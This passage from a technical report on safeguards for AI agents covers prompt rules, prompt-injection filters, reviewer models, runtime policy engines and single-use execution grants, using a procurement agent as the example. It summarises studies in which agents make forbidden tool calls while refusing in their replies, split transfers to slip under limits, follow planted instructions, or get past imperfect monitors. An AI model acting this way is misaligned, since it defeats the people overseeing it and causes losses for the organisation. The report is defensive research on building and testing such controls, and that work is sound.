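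When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified vendors and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 made breaking the rule look cheaper, and compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Wording also affected compliance, which fell from 83% to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash when the prompt said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases.

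The researchers used this softer wording to test claims of authority. When a note said a manager had given the agent free choice of vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. Some models resisted a user who bluntly claimed the right to decide, but all did poorly when the user mentioned a deadline. With a small fine, none then complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law "regardless of user request" raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance to 100%, but the other eleven models stayed at 45% or below.

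The softer wording may exaggerate the problem, because it doesn't order the model to do anything. The models also only recommended vendors, and most were open-weight models rather than the strongest available. Still, the results give companies reason to write rules as commands and leave out the fines. Companies also shouldn't rely on a prompt to enforce a limit that a buyer in a hurry will want to break.

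Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured tool calls directly in *Mind the GAP*. In February 2026, they gave six models mock tools and asked for forbidden data in six regulated fields, such as finance and employment. Under a neutral prompt, 31% of GPT-5.2's runs and 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's had no forbidden call. Telling the models to check that each call was authorised raised these shares to 73% and 95%, while encouraging tool use lowered GPT-5.2's to 16%. Sonnet scored higher largely because it made no tool calls in most runs. Among neutral-prompt runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% had no forbidden call, depending on the model.

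Even with the safety instructions, models refused in their replies but made the forbidden call anyway in 219 runs. Anyone reading only the replies would have counted these runs as safe. In another run, Sonnet correctly identified the request as manipulation in its reasoning, but then tried to read four live credentials because it assumed the tools had their own access controls. In that run the tools did have them, and they blocked the attempt.

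### Prompt injection and input filters

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them instead of its developer's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a vendor's quote. Both are possible because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads together as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

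An input filter scans this material before the model uses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter in the company's coding agent that examines file contents, web pages and other tool results. If a passage looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the filter adds a warning and passes the text to the model. Other systems abandon the task at the first sign of an attack, which is safer but lets anyone who can plant a suspicious sentence stop the agent from working.

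*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, January 2026) compared the two responses, using an agent built on GPT-4o and a detector the team had trained on tool calls. On one benchmark, 56% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, which completed 27% of its legitimate tasks. Abandoning the task whenever the detector found an attack cut the attack success rate to about 1%, but the agent then completed only 21% of its tasks. When the agent instead received the detector's explanation and could try again, about 1% of attacks succeeded and it completed 43% of its tasks.

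Newer models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each in July. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards on. Without the safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on its safeguards, which cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated those safeguards.

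Anthropic commissioned these tests, and the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the system in use. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and a fraudulent vendor sends twenty different quotes, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Output classifiers and self-checks

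An output classifier is a separate model that checks what the agent is about to say or send. Examples in *guardscope* (2026) include Llama Guard, which screens text for unsafe content, and Presidio, which finds and removes sensitive data.

Classifiers built for conversation can miss dangerous tool calls, since a payment to the wrong account, for example, contains no offensive words. Mou and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe calls in a dataset where users asked for something harmful, but only 15% and 22% in two datasets that included prompt injection. Qwen3Guard, another conversation classifier, caught 8% and 2% in those two. The researchers' own detector caught 94% and 89%, although some of its training data came from the same source as the dataset where it caught 94%.

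In a self-check, the application asks the agent to review its own plan or answer. IMDA suggests having the agent compare its plan with the user's instructions, or summarise the task and ask for clarification before starting. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's case studies, uses this kind of check for an agent that fills in security questionnaires. A judge model and a set of automatic scores test whether the evidence supports each answer, and the agent revises its work. If the agent hasn't passed both tests after three attempts, the system stops it.

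Self-checks can correct ordinary mistakes. Okamoto and colleagues found that when a user asked the procurement chatbots to double-check, most compliant answers stayed compliant and many of the others improved. GLM 4.7 Flash, however, tended to abandon its compliant answers and keep the noncompliant ones. Self-checks are probably weaker against prompt injection, because the planted text is usually still in the model's input when it reviews its work.

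### A second model that reviews tool calls

An application can also send each proposed call to another model, which allows or blocks it before it runs. Anthropic added such a reviewer to Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). The reviewer doesn't check file reads or edits to files within the project. For most other actions, it first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

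The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a file can't reach it. But the reviewer also can't tell whether a job number came from a database or the agent made it up. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a reviewer that receives up to 20 earlier steps and notes on each tool's effects. It also fails closed, blocking the action if the check breaks down or takes too long.

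These reviewers stop actions before they happen, much as runtime enforcement does. This report treats Anthropic's reviewer as a guardrail because it is part of the agent's application, doesn't review every action, and uses a model to make its decisions.

In March, Anthropic reported that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. In a separate set of 52 dangerous actions from real attempts by agents, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

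By August, Anthropic had tested the reviewer on 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, and it blocked 89%. On synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a steady improvement since March. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

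*StepGuard* (2026) found that false alarms often came from a model giving too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context that the agent had handled safely. Many misses involved harm that became clear only across several steps. Guardrails can also cause problems. In *AgentGuard* (2026), human reviewers credited a set of guardrails for coding agents with 129 safety gains and blamed it for 32 adverse effects. Most of the adverse effects were disruptions to harmless tasks, but seven involved unsafe behaviour that hadn't occurred without the guardrails.

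Simpler checks can help too. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked proposed tool calls for missing inputs, skipped steps and unnecessary tool use. The checks corrected 19.9% of failures, leaving about four in five, and had a false positive rate of 0.5%. They scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher than a safety-focused system prompt, depending on the model. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which makes one of the agent platforms in the benchmark.

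### Why a 95% catch rate is not enough

Older studies of agents give much worse results. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, December 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases, and none achieved a safety score above 60%. Newer models do far better on several similar tests. *SABER* (June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had unsafe rates near zero on most of the existing benchmarks it examined, though both exceeded 30% on one. Part of the improvement may come from refusing too much, since the two models complied with only 32% and 54% of requests in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal.

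Recognising a consequential action is a separate skill. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 4,939 actions from 193 websites, which trained annotators labelled safe, low-risk or high-risk. They labelled both posting a public review and deleting an account high-risk. GPT-4o, the most accurate general model on average, caught between 24% and 55% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set and the format in which it received the page. Training a small model on the data raised its catch rate from 20% to 76%, but the rate was only 67% on types of website that weren't in its training data. The general models tested are now old, but the paper's objection to a 95% catch rate still holds, because one high-risk action in 20 would get through.

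False alarms are also a problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Actions | Flagged on average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 199.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 209 |

Someone has to deal with about 209 alarms, of which fewer than 10 are real. The filter is still useful, since checking 209 actions is much easier than checking 10,000. But a person who sees about 20 false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully.

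Catching every harmful action would barely change this ratio. Reducing the false alarm rate to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured would leave about 40 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in five would be real. A company choosing a filter should therefore ask for the filter's false alarm rate on ordinary work as well as its catch rate, and estimate how many alarms staff would face each day.

### When to use a structural limit instead

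A structural limit restricts what the system can do, whereas a prompt-level limit is an instruction to the model about how to behave. IMDA prefers access controls to instructions, and more broadly advises using structural and rule-based limits where possible, especially for riskier actions. For instance, if an agent must follow a fixed procedure, building the order of steps into the software is more reliable than describing it in a prompt. Prompt-level safeguards also tend to vary between users, while an organisation can apply system-level ones consistently. Where a limit is unreliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

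Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in the same framework, applies this approach to its payroll agent. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure hardware environment that performs the sensitive calculations. The agent receives only reference codes and the reasons for any problems, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal salaries.

The procurement company could replace some of its instructions in a similar way.

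| Aim | Prompt-level version | Structural version |
|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved vendors | "Use approved vendors only" | The ordering tool accepts only vendor numbers from the directory |
| Match each invoice to an order before paying | "Always check the order first" | The payment tool opens only after a program has matched the two |
| Keep rivals' prices confidential | "Never reveal another vendor's price" | A separate program compares the prices and gives the agent only a ranking |
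| Promise vendors nothing by accident | "Do not make commitments" | Fixed message templates, which would rule out most real correspondence |

The measure in the third row would have protected the rival's price but made the agent less useful in negotiations. The last row shows where structural limits become too restrictive. A vendor might read "we look forward to your delivery on Monday" as an order, and no list of forbidden words would catch every sentence like that. A model can check whether a message sounds like a commitment, reveals a price indirectly or insults an applicant. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where a risk is hard to define with fixed rules.

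Guardrails also let fewer bad proposals reach later checks, which blocking alone may not do. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in forbidden attempts when outside software blocked them, although their test could have missed a small drop. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced the share of GPT-5.2's runs with a forbidden attempt from 69% to 27%. The procurement company would still need something to stop the remaining attempts, but its managers would have fewer bad orders to review.

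## How a runtime policy engine judges a proposed action

Some bad orders will get past the guardrails, so the procurement company also needs a check outside the agent. A policy engine is a program that compares each proposed action with written rules and returns a decision before the action takes effect. Most of the engines described below decide without a language model, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer.

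### One order, from request to record

Suppose the agent calls `issue_purchase_order` for twelve office chairs, costing EUR 3,200, from an approved vendor. The EUR 5,000 limit applies to the day's total, and the agent ordered EUR 2,400 of desks from the same vendor this morning. The chairs would bring the total to EUR 5,600, which is over the limit.

The call has to reach the engine before it reaches the purchasing system. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for such engines, proposes four places to intercept the call: a gateway between the agent and its tools, the software framework the agent runs in, the operating system, or a connection offered by the agent's supplier. A gateway suits the procurement agent because all six of its tools can sit behind one.

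Interception works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent could skip the call to the engine, and enforced if no action can run without passing through the engine. An agent that can write code might contact the purchasing system directly. The company can prevent this by giving the purchasing system's credential to the gateway instead of the agent.

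Next, the engine gathers facts. In *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), each request to the engine contains the agent's identity, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the time and any supporting evidence. For the chairs, the engine also needs the vendor's status and the orders already placed today. It should get these from the purchasing system, because the agent may have them wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a low-cost agent and found that 78% of failures left a wrong result in the system without an error message from the tool.

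Facts can also change as they pass from one agent to another. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give an invented example in which an insurance application with three or more irregularities must go to a senior person. One application has four. One step finds that two addresses belong to the same property, another removes a duplicate loss, and another treats a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The final check counts one irregularity and lets the application through. Each step stayed within its authority, but their combined effect was that the application skipped senior review. The remedy is to recount from the original documents. For the same reason, the procurement engine should calculate the total from the actual orders and not rely on the agent's summary of them.

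The engine then evaluates the rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for writing them. The company's limit might look like this:

```
rule @large_vendor_total
trigger issue_purchase_order
check vendor_total_today_over(5000)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that starts the check. The next line is the condition, and the line after that is the response, which here requires a person to inspect the order.

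Several rules can match one action. In VeriWeave Govern, a prohibition overrides a requirement for review, and a requirement for review overrides a permission, whatever order the rules appear in. The order for chairs matches both the rule above, which requires review, and a rule that permits orders to approved vendors, so it goes to review. An action that matches no rule also goes to a person. Some rules require a particular type of evidence. If a payment needs a matching purchase order, emails from the vendor saying that the invoice is correct do not meet the requirement, however many there are.

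Errico's specification allows five decisions.

| Decision | Effect | Procurement example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs unchanged | The chairs, if there had been no desks |
| Deny | The action does not run | An order to a vendor outside the directory |
| Delay | The action waits for missing information | An order to a vendor whose approval is being renewed |
| Escalate | The action waits for a named person | The chairs, because of the desks |
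| Rewrite | The action runs in a changed form | A message to a vendor, with the missing AI notice added |

Rewriting a proposed action is safest when it doesn't change what the action is meant to do. The engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never has to hold the credential. Reducing the chair order to six to fit the limit would be worse than asking a person, because it would buy a number of chairs that nobody wanted.

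Finally, the engine stores the request, the facts, the version of the rules and the decision, so that an auditor can repeat the evaluation. If the engine cannot complete the check, it should fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action. An order for chairs would then arrive late, which is usually better than letting every order through unchecked.

### A score for each rule

Kaptein and colleagues describe this process with a mathematical model. Each policy is a function of four inputs:

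π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. P is its execution path so far, s\* is the proposed action with its inputs, and Σ is a set of facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The function is supposed to return the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions.

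In practice, most policies return only 0 or 1. For example, an approval policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval. Other policies return values in between. A policy against data leaks might label everything the agent reads with a sensitivity level from 0 to 10. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy returns the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by 10.

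Access control is a special case of this model. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 otherwise, regardless of the path, the action's inputs and the shared facts, so it could not stop the procurement agent from leaking a rival's price.

A system prompt falls outside the model because it doesn't evaluate proposed actions. An instruction to order only from approved vendors makes a forbidden order less likely, but it doesn't check the order if the agent proposes one.

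This conceptual paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan also work for Kyvvu, which develops such an engine. The model is still useful for finding out which facts a rule needs, even if a company doesn't trust the numbers.

### Combining the scores

The engine combines the scores of all the policies into one:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms together. Suppose the agent proposes sending a message to a vendor. The vendor is approved, so the vendor policy scores 0. The agent has read material at sensitivity level 2 out of 10, so the leak policy scores 0.2. The policy limiting task length scores 0.1, because the agent has used 10 of its 100 permitted steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28. The company chooses the thresholds above which the engine refers the action to a person or blocks it.

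Reading 0.28 as a probability assumes the violations are independent. They may not be, since an agent that has taken many steps has had more chances to read something sensitive. If the two violations overlap as much as possible, the chance of at least one is 0.2, and if they never occur together it is 0.3. The difference is small here but grows with the number of policies. Twenty policies scoring 0.05 each give a combined score of 0.64, while the true probability could be anything from 0.05 to 1. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that many low scores can together block an action no single policy would have blocked.

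Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, avoid the assumption by computing an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the individual risks are related. In their example, a classifier gives one message a 0.45 chance of containing confidential information and another a 0.25 chance. Both would pass if each were checked separately against a threshold of 0.5. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.7, so an engine that used the upper limit would block the agent from sending them to an outside service. Such an engine will also block some safe actions.

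A more basic problem is that the inputs may not be probabilities. If an agent has read material at level 2 out of 10, that does not mean its message has a 20% chance of leaking it. Kyvvu's engine uses its scores as indicators of severity, because nobody has yet compared them with actual rates of violation.

### A risk budget for all the agents

An engine could prevent every violation by blocking every task, so the model also includes the value of the work. The organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected number of violating tasks at any moment within a budget, B. If B is 0.1, a hundred tasks with a score of 0.001 each would use up the budget. The model doesn't specify which tasks to stop when that happens.

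As defined, the budget counts only the score at a task's final step. If an agent sends a doubtful message and then searches the vendor directory, the budget would count only the search's low score for that task. A company using the budget would do better to record the highest score in each task.

An expected count of violations is also a poor measure of irreversible losses, because it treats every violation alike. Suppose one task has a 10% chance of ordering EUR 30 of the wrong paper, and another has a 0.1% chance of destroying records worth EUR 2 million. By count, the paper order is a hundred times worse. Weighting each probability by the size of the loss gives EUR 3 for the paper order and EUR 2,000 for the records, which is a much better guide. Kaptein and colleagues say such weights are easy to add.

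A company should forbid outright any action that could bankrupt it, however much of the budget remains. Weighting relies on an average, which makes sense for losses the company can absorb many times over. But a company that goes bankrupt after losing its records can't benefit from the thousands of later tasks that would have gone well. Errico's specification has a category for actions that the engine blocks whatever the context, such as deleting a live database.

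### Orders that pass one at a time

Suppose the agent places twenty orders of EUR 4,900 in one day. Each is below the EUR 5,000 threshold, but the total is EUR 98,000. A rule that checks only the proposed order passes all twenty, and making it more accurate would not help, because no single order exceeds the threshold. The rule has to count the earlier orders as well.

The company's rule adds up orders to the same vendor, so it would stop the second order if all twenty went to one vendor, but none if each went to a different vendor. The deployment record caps unapproved payments at EUR 20,000 a day but sets no such cap on orders. The company should cap orders too, because the payment cap would only delay payment for goods it had already agreed to buy.

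The execution path may not contain enough information to apply that cap. If each order is a separate task, each has its own path, and the total exists only in the shared facts. The engine also has to identify which orders count toward the same cap. Kurady and colleagues point out that record-keeping cannot produce the right total if one party appears under several identities. For example, a vendor with two directory entries would in effect have two daily limits.

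Agents may split orders because a limit gets in the way of their task. In a test in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), an agent received instructions to transfer 600 credits despite a daily limit of 500, along with a suggestion to split the transfer. The agent moved 350 and then tried to move 300 more. The checking program kept a running total and blocked the second transfer. A company should therefore be careful with the messages its engine sends back. "Blocked: orders over EUR 5,000 need approval" helps the agent correct an honest mistake, but it also reveals what size of order will pass.

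### Rules that need facts about several agents

Some rules depend on what other agents have done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Each acts within its own permissions, but their exchange may pass confidential information across the barrier between advisers and traders. The engine can prevent this by recording which side of the barrier each agent has read from. If an agent that has read from one side proposes an action involving the other, the information-barrier rule returns 1.

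The procurement company could use such a rule if it split the work between one agent that reads contracts and another that writes to vendors. When the reading agent opened a rival's contract, the engine would mark it, and the mark would pass to the writing agent with any text the reading agent sent. The engine would then hold the writing agent's next message to another vendor. The rule would catch even an indirect hint at the rival's price because it depends on where the information came from.

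The rule would also stop many harmless messages, since comparing prices requires reading contracts. That matters little here because a person already reviews the ten or so messages the company's agent sends to vendors each day. A company that sent thousands would need a narrower rule. Another open question is how much information should pass from one agent's record to another's. Kaptein and colleagues suggest passing at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier marks.

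Shared facts can change between the check and the action. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent nine of its ten daily credits when two agents each ask to spend one more at once. Each check uses the total of nine, so both pass and the team spends eleven. To prevent this, the engine has to reserve the credit or lock the budget until the action is complete.

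Peng and Wu tested this with a scripted purchasing workload that involved no language model. They compared a prototype called MasuGate with two existing tools, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. With Microsoft's toolkit, an average of 12.6 of 71.6 completed purchases relied on a decision that was no longer valid, compared with 41.4 of 107.6 with Omnigent and none with MasuGate. Microsoft's toolkit kept each agent within its daily cost limit throughout, using a built-in control, and failed only on team budgets and stock kept in a separate database. The results therefore partly reflect how the test connected the tools to that database, but a company that connected them in the same way would have the same problem.

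The simplest way to prevent the problem is a single lock that makes all actions run one at a time. MasuGate lets purchases from unrelated budgets proceed together, so it handled 64% more actions per second than the single lock when each action took ten milliseconds. It handled 13% fewer when each action took almost no time.

### Checking before, during or after the action

A policy engine can prevent a violation only if it runs before the action. Some suppliers of hosted agents provide logs but no way to intercept the agent's actions, so an engine can only report violations afterwards. The company can then bar the agent from starting its next task, but it can't recover a payment that the bank can no longer recall.

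A rule's description may not make clear whether the engine blocks an action or only reports it. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that tracks sequences of steps. When an agent starts a bank transfer, the engine begins waiting for a manager's approval, and it may report a violation if none arrives within 60 seconds. This protects the money only if something holds the transfer during that minute. Otherwise, the money will already have left when the engine reports the missing approval.

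MI9 also tolerates some missed violations. The engine may overlook one if records of an agent's steps arrive too late or out of order, but its designers say such delays will never make it halt legitimate work. They argue that a wrongful halt often does more harm than an occasional miss. That may be true for an agent that writes market reports, but failing closed is the better default for one that makes irrecoverable payments.

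Some actions also need checking while they run. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 trials with simulated robots. Checks before execution stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods of filtering actions beforehand did equally well. But those filters could not react when conditions changed after a robot had started moving. Continuous monitoring cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. An office agent seldom needs continuous monitoring for a single payment, which is over in an instant. It would help with a batch of 200 payments, which the engine could stop if the first few went wrong.

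### Delay, wrong blocks and missed violations

The developers of each system in this table tested it themselves.

| System and testers | Delay | Wrong blocks and needless reviews | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave Govern, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | 10.4 ms per request on average | 30 of 150 cases sent to a person needlessly | None of the 70 cases that needed review or refusal got through |
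| MI9, Wang and colleagues | Not among the reported metrics | 0.0121% of detections were false alarms | 0.19% undetected, but 42% of attempts not blocked |
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | 1 to 3 ms to evaluate a rule's conditions | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Fewer than 10% of unsafe code runs |

The tests used different tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that delay is rarely a good reason to do without an engine, since a language model often takes seconds to choose the next step. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds on a short list of commands. The engine made one wrong decision, blocking a deletion it should have referred to the user. Checks that call a language model take much longer. *VIGIL* (2026) needed 4.38 seconds to check a sequence of steps, and a single model call took 92.5% of that time.

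VeriWeave Govern also wrongly allowed no actions in 60,000 synthetic cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the answer key followed the same principles as the engine. The cases are more useful for showing which parts of the engine matter. Without its requirement for evidence, the engine wrongly allowed 29% of them.

The 150 cases in the table are a better test. They were invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one. The engine permitted none of the 70 cases that the labellers would not have allowed, but its true rate of wrong permissions could still be about 4%. Of the 80 cases that they would have allowed, it sent 30 to review.

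A language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human labels. It made four mistakes in the 150 cases, none of which wrongly permitted an action, and averaged 1.34 seconds per case. This is evidence against the view that only fixed rules belong in the engine. However, the researchers ran their deliberately deceptive cases only in the synthetic test, which did not include Gemma, so the result doesn't show how it would handle forged or misleading evidence. A company could reasonably use such a model to find needless reviews while leaving prohibitions to fixed rules.

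MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios but blocked only 57.8% of attempts while the agent was running. For irreversible actions, the blocking rate matters more. The test was entirely artificial, since versions of Google's Gemini wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results.

AgentSpec's developers wrote the rules for its coding test from the dataset's descriptions of the risks. A company would not have such descriptions in advance. The checks also run inside the agent's software framework, so they would be less secure than a separate gateway if an agent could alter its own software.

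Rules not tailored to the task do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. People would soon switch off an engine that interrupted legitimate purchases that often.

### Is this only access control under a new name?

Much of how runtime policy engines work comes from earlier work on access control. Solko-Breslin and colleagues trace these engines back to the reference monitor, a program that checks every access to a protected resource, which Anderson described in 1972. Kurady and colleagues say that monitoring a whole sequence of steps is not new. In the 150-case test, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two general-purpose policy engines already used for access control, made the same number and kind of mistakes as VeriWeave Govern.

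Errico replies that traditional access control evaluates fixed attributes, such as a user's role, and does not keep track of what has happened during a session. Access control can still take the day's spending into account if the application looks it up and passes it to the engine as another attribute. That is enough unless two agents spend from the same budget at once, in which case the engine needs some control over the budget itself until the action is complete. The tests by Peng and Wu show what can happen without that control.

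So the novelty is mostly in the facts the engine uses and in keeping them correct, not in how it evaluates rules. The procurement company can probably use a policy engine it already owns and spend its money on connecting that engine to the purchasing system. It may not need a new engine for every tool, because *Reason Less, Verify More* found that extra checks added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. If the purchasing system already rejects orders to unapproved vendors, a second check of the same rule mainly protects against mistakes in the first.

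### Who writes and calibrates the rules

The purchasing department knows which orders are suspicious but probably can't program, while the engineers can program but don't know which orders are suspicious. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, such as "this type of action needs approval above this amount", so that compliance staff only have to fill in the details. Keeping the rules separate from the tools' code also makes them easier to change. Peng and Wu tried five changes, such as replacing a one-day limit with a seven-day one. These required changing 4 lines of trusted code with MasuGate, compared with 22 when the rules were part of that code.

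A language model can write a first draft of the rules. AgentSpec used OpenAI's o1 to write rules from a few examples, and these caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous spills, the model banned a robot from pouring anything, which would also stop it from watering plants. A person should review the rules, since both faults are easy to see when reading them.

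The people who write rules may also be stricter than the organisation needs. Before the independent labelling, VeriWeave Govern's developers had marked for review the 30 cases that both outside labellers would have allowed. A company can detect excessive strictness by running new rules in a mode that records decisions without acting on them. The procurement agent's month of supervised trials is a good time to do this. If the new rules would have sent forty orders a day to the head of purchasing, the company can correct them before they block anything. It should test the rules together, because rules that each look sensible may jointly stop most useful work.

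Rules that return only 0 or 1 don't need calibrating, and they cover most of what the procurement company wants to check, such as approved vendors, spending limits and matching invoices. Calibration matters for a rule that relies on a classifier, such as one that detects confidential prices in messages. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on labelled examples and using a cautious estimate of its failure rate. If the classifier misses none of 100 confidential messages, the company can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of similar ones.

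That estimate assumes that an attacker cannot influence when the classifier fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and leave testing it to others. But a vendor who plants instructions in a quote can also tell the agent how to phrase the price, and may find wording that the classifier misses every time.

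## Tying permission to the exact action that runs

Suppose a manager approves a EUR 9,000 order for ten laptops at 10 a.m., and the procurement agent sends it to the vendor at 3 p.m. The decision was sound when the manager made it, but several things could make it wrong by the time the order is sent.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount | The vendor raises its price, and the agent updates the total to EUR 9,600 |
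| Recipient | The agent swaps in the number of a similarly named vendor |
| Evidence | The vendor's approved status expires at noon |
| Policy | The finance director suspends laptop purchases |
| System state | Another department spends the same budget |

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It is an old problem, but agents make the gap longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains why the gap arises for agents that use a web browser. The model reads a page and then takes seconds or longer to choose its next action, and the page can change in the meantime. The browser offers no way to check the page and act on it in a single step. Waiting for a person's approval can stretch the gap to hours.

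### From an approval to a single-use grant

The remedy is to permit one exact action instead of "the laptop order" in general. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for doing this. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a similar system built around an "action authorization boundary", a checkpoint between the agent's reasoning and the outside world where software must permit, defer or deny each action.

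The software begins by putting the proposed action in a fixed form. A model can word the same request in many ways, so Faramesh sorts the fields, fills in defaults, standardises synonyms and drops the agent's explanations. For the laptops, the result might be:

```
operation: issue_purchase_order
vendor: V-2071
item: laptop-14
quantity: 10
total: EUR 9000.00
```

Wu and colleagues require every detail that matters to have a single value by this point. An order for "up to ten laptops" would not qualify, because the number would still have to be chosen after the approval.

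The software then computes a digest, a short code derived from the fixed form. The same form always gives the same digest, but changing 9,000 to 9,600 changes it. With a good method, it is practically impossible to find two different orders with the same digest.

If the policy engine and the manager both approve, the software issues an execution grant, a short-lived permission that covers only one exact action. The grant contains the digest, an expiry time and a reference to a record of the evidence and rule versions behind the decision. Wu and colleagues keep this record separate from the grant because a record that an order was acceptable is not permission to place it. A new grant has the status "issued", which can change only once, to consumed, expired or revoked.

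At three o'clock, the component that places the order recomputes the digest from the order it is about to send. It checks that the digest matches, the rule versions are unchanged, the evidence is still valid and nobody has used or revoked the grant. If every check passes, it marks the grant as consumed and places the order in one indivisible step. If any check fails, it refuses. The EUR 9,600 order then needs a new decision, even though it may be a good order.

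Whoever defines the fixed form must judge which differences matter. In one of Fatmi's examples, an email reading "ok" produces the same digest with or without a space at the end. Ignoring the space is harmless in an email, but a space can distinguish two file names. If the software treated two similar vendor names as one vendor, the digests would match and the order could go to the wrong firm, so vendor numbers are safer than names.

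A single-use grant also doesn't stop an agent from paying an invoice twice, because it could ask for a second grant. The policy engine still has to check whether the company has already paid that invoice. Faramesh instead lets each digest run only once. This blocks the duplicate payment, but it could also block next month's identical paper order unless the fixed form includes something like an order number.

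### What the two projects tested

Wu and colleagues built a small program only for digital currency transfers. In their example, a request allows up to 10,000 units to go to one approved recipient, and the agent proposes sending 7,500. The program checks that the recipient is on the approved list, the account holds enough money and enough people have approved the transfer. It also applies a permanent limit of 10,000 units and an everyday limit of 9,000. Everyday rules can only tighten the permanent ones.

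All 34 tests of the decision gave the expected result, as did all 15 tests of changes and the grant's life cycle. For example, changing the recipient after approval made the grant unusable. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, exactly one request succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant ran at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no transfer went through after a revocation.

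The program kept its grants in memory and moved no real money, so these results show that the rules are precise enough to implement, not that a bank could rely on them. Writing a separate program to verify the decisions helped the researchers find and correct a mismatch during development, when the two programs classified a request with an empty target field differently.

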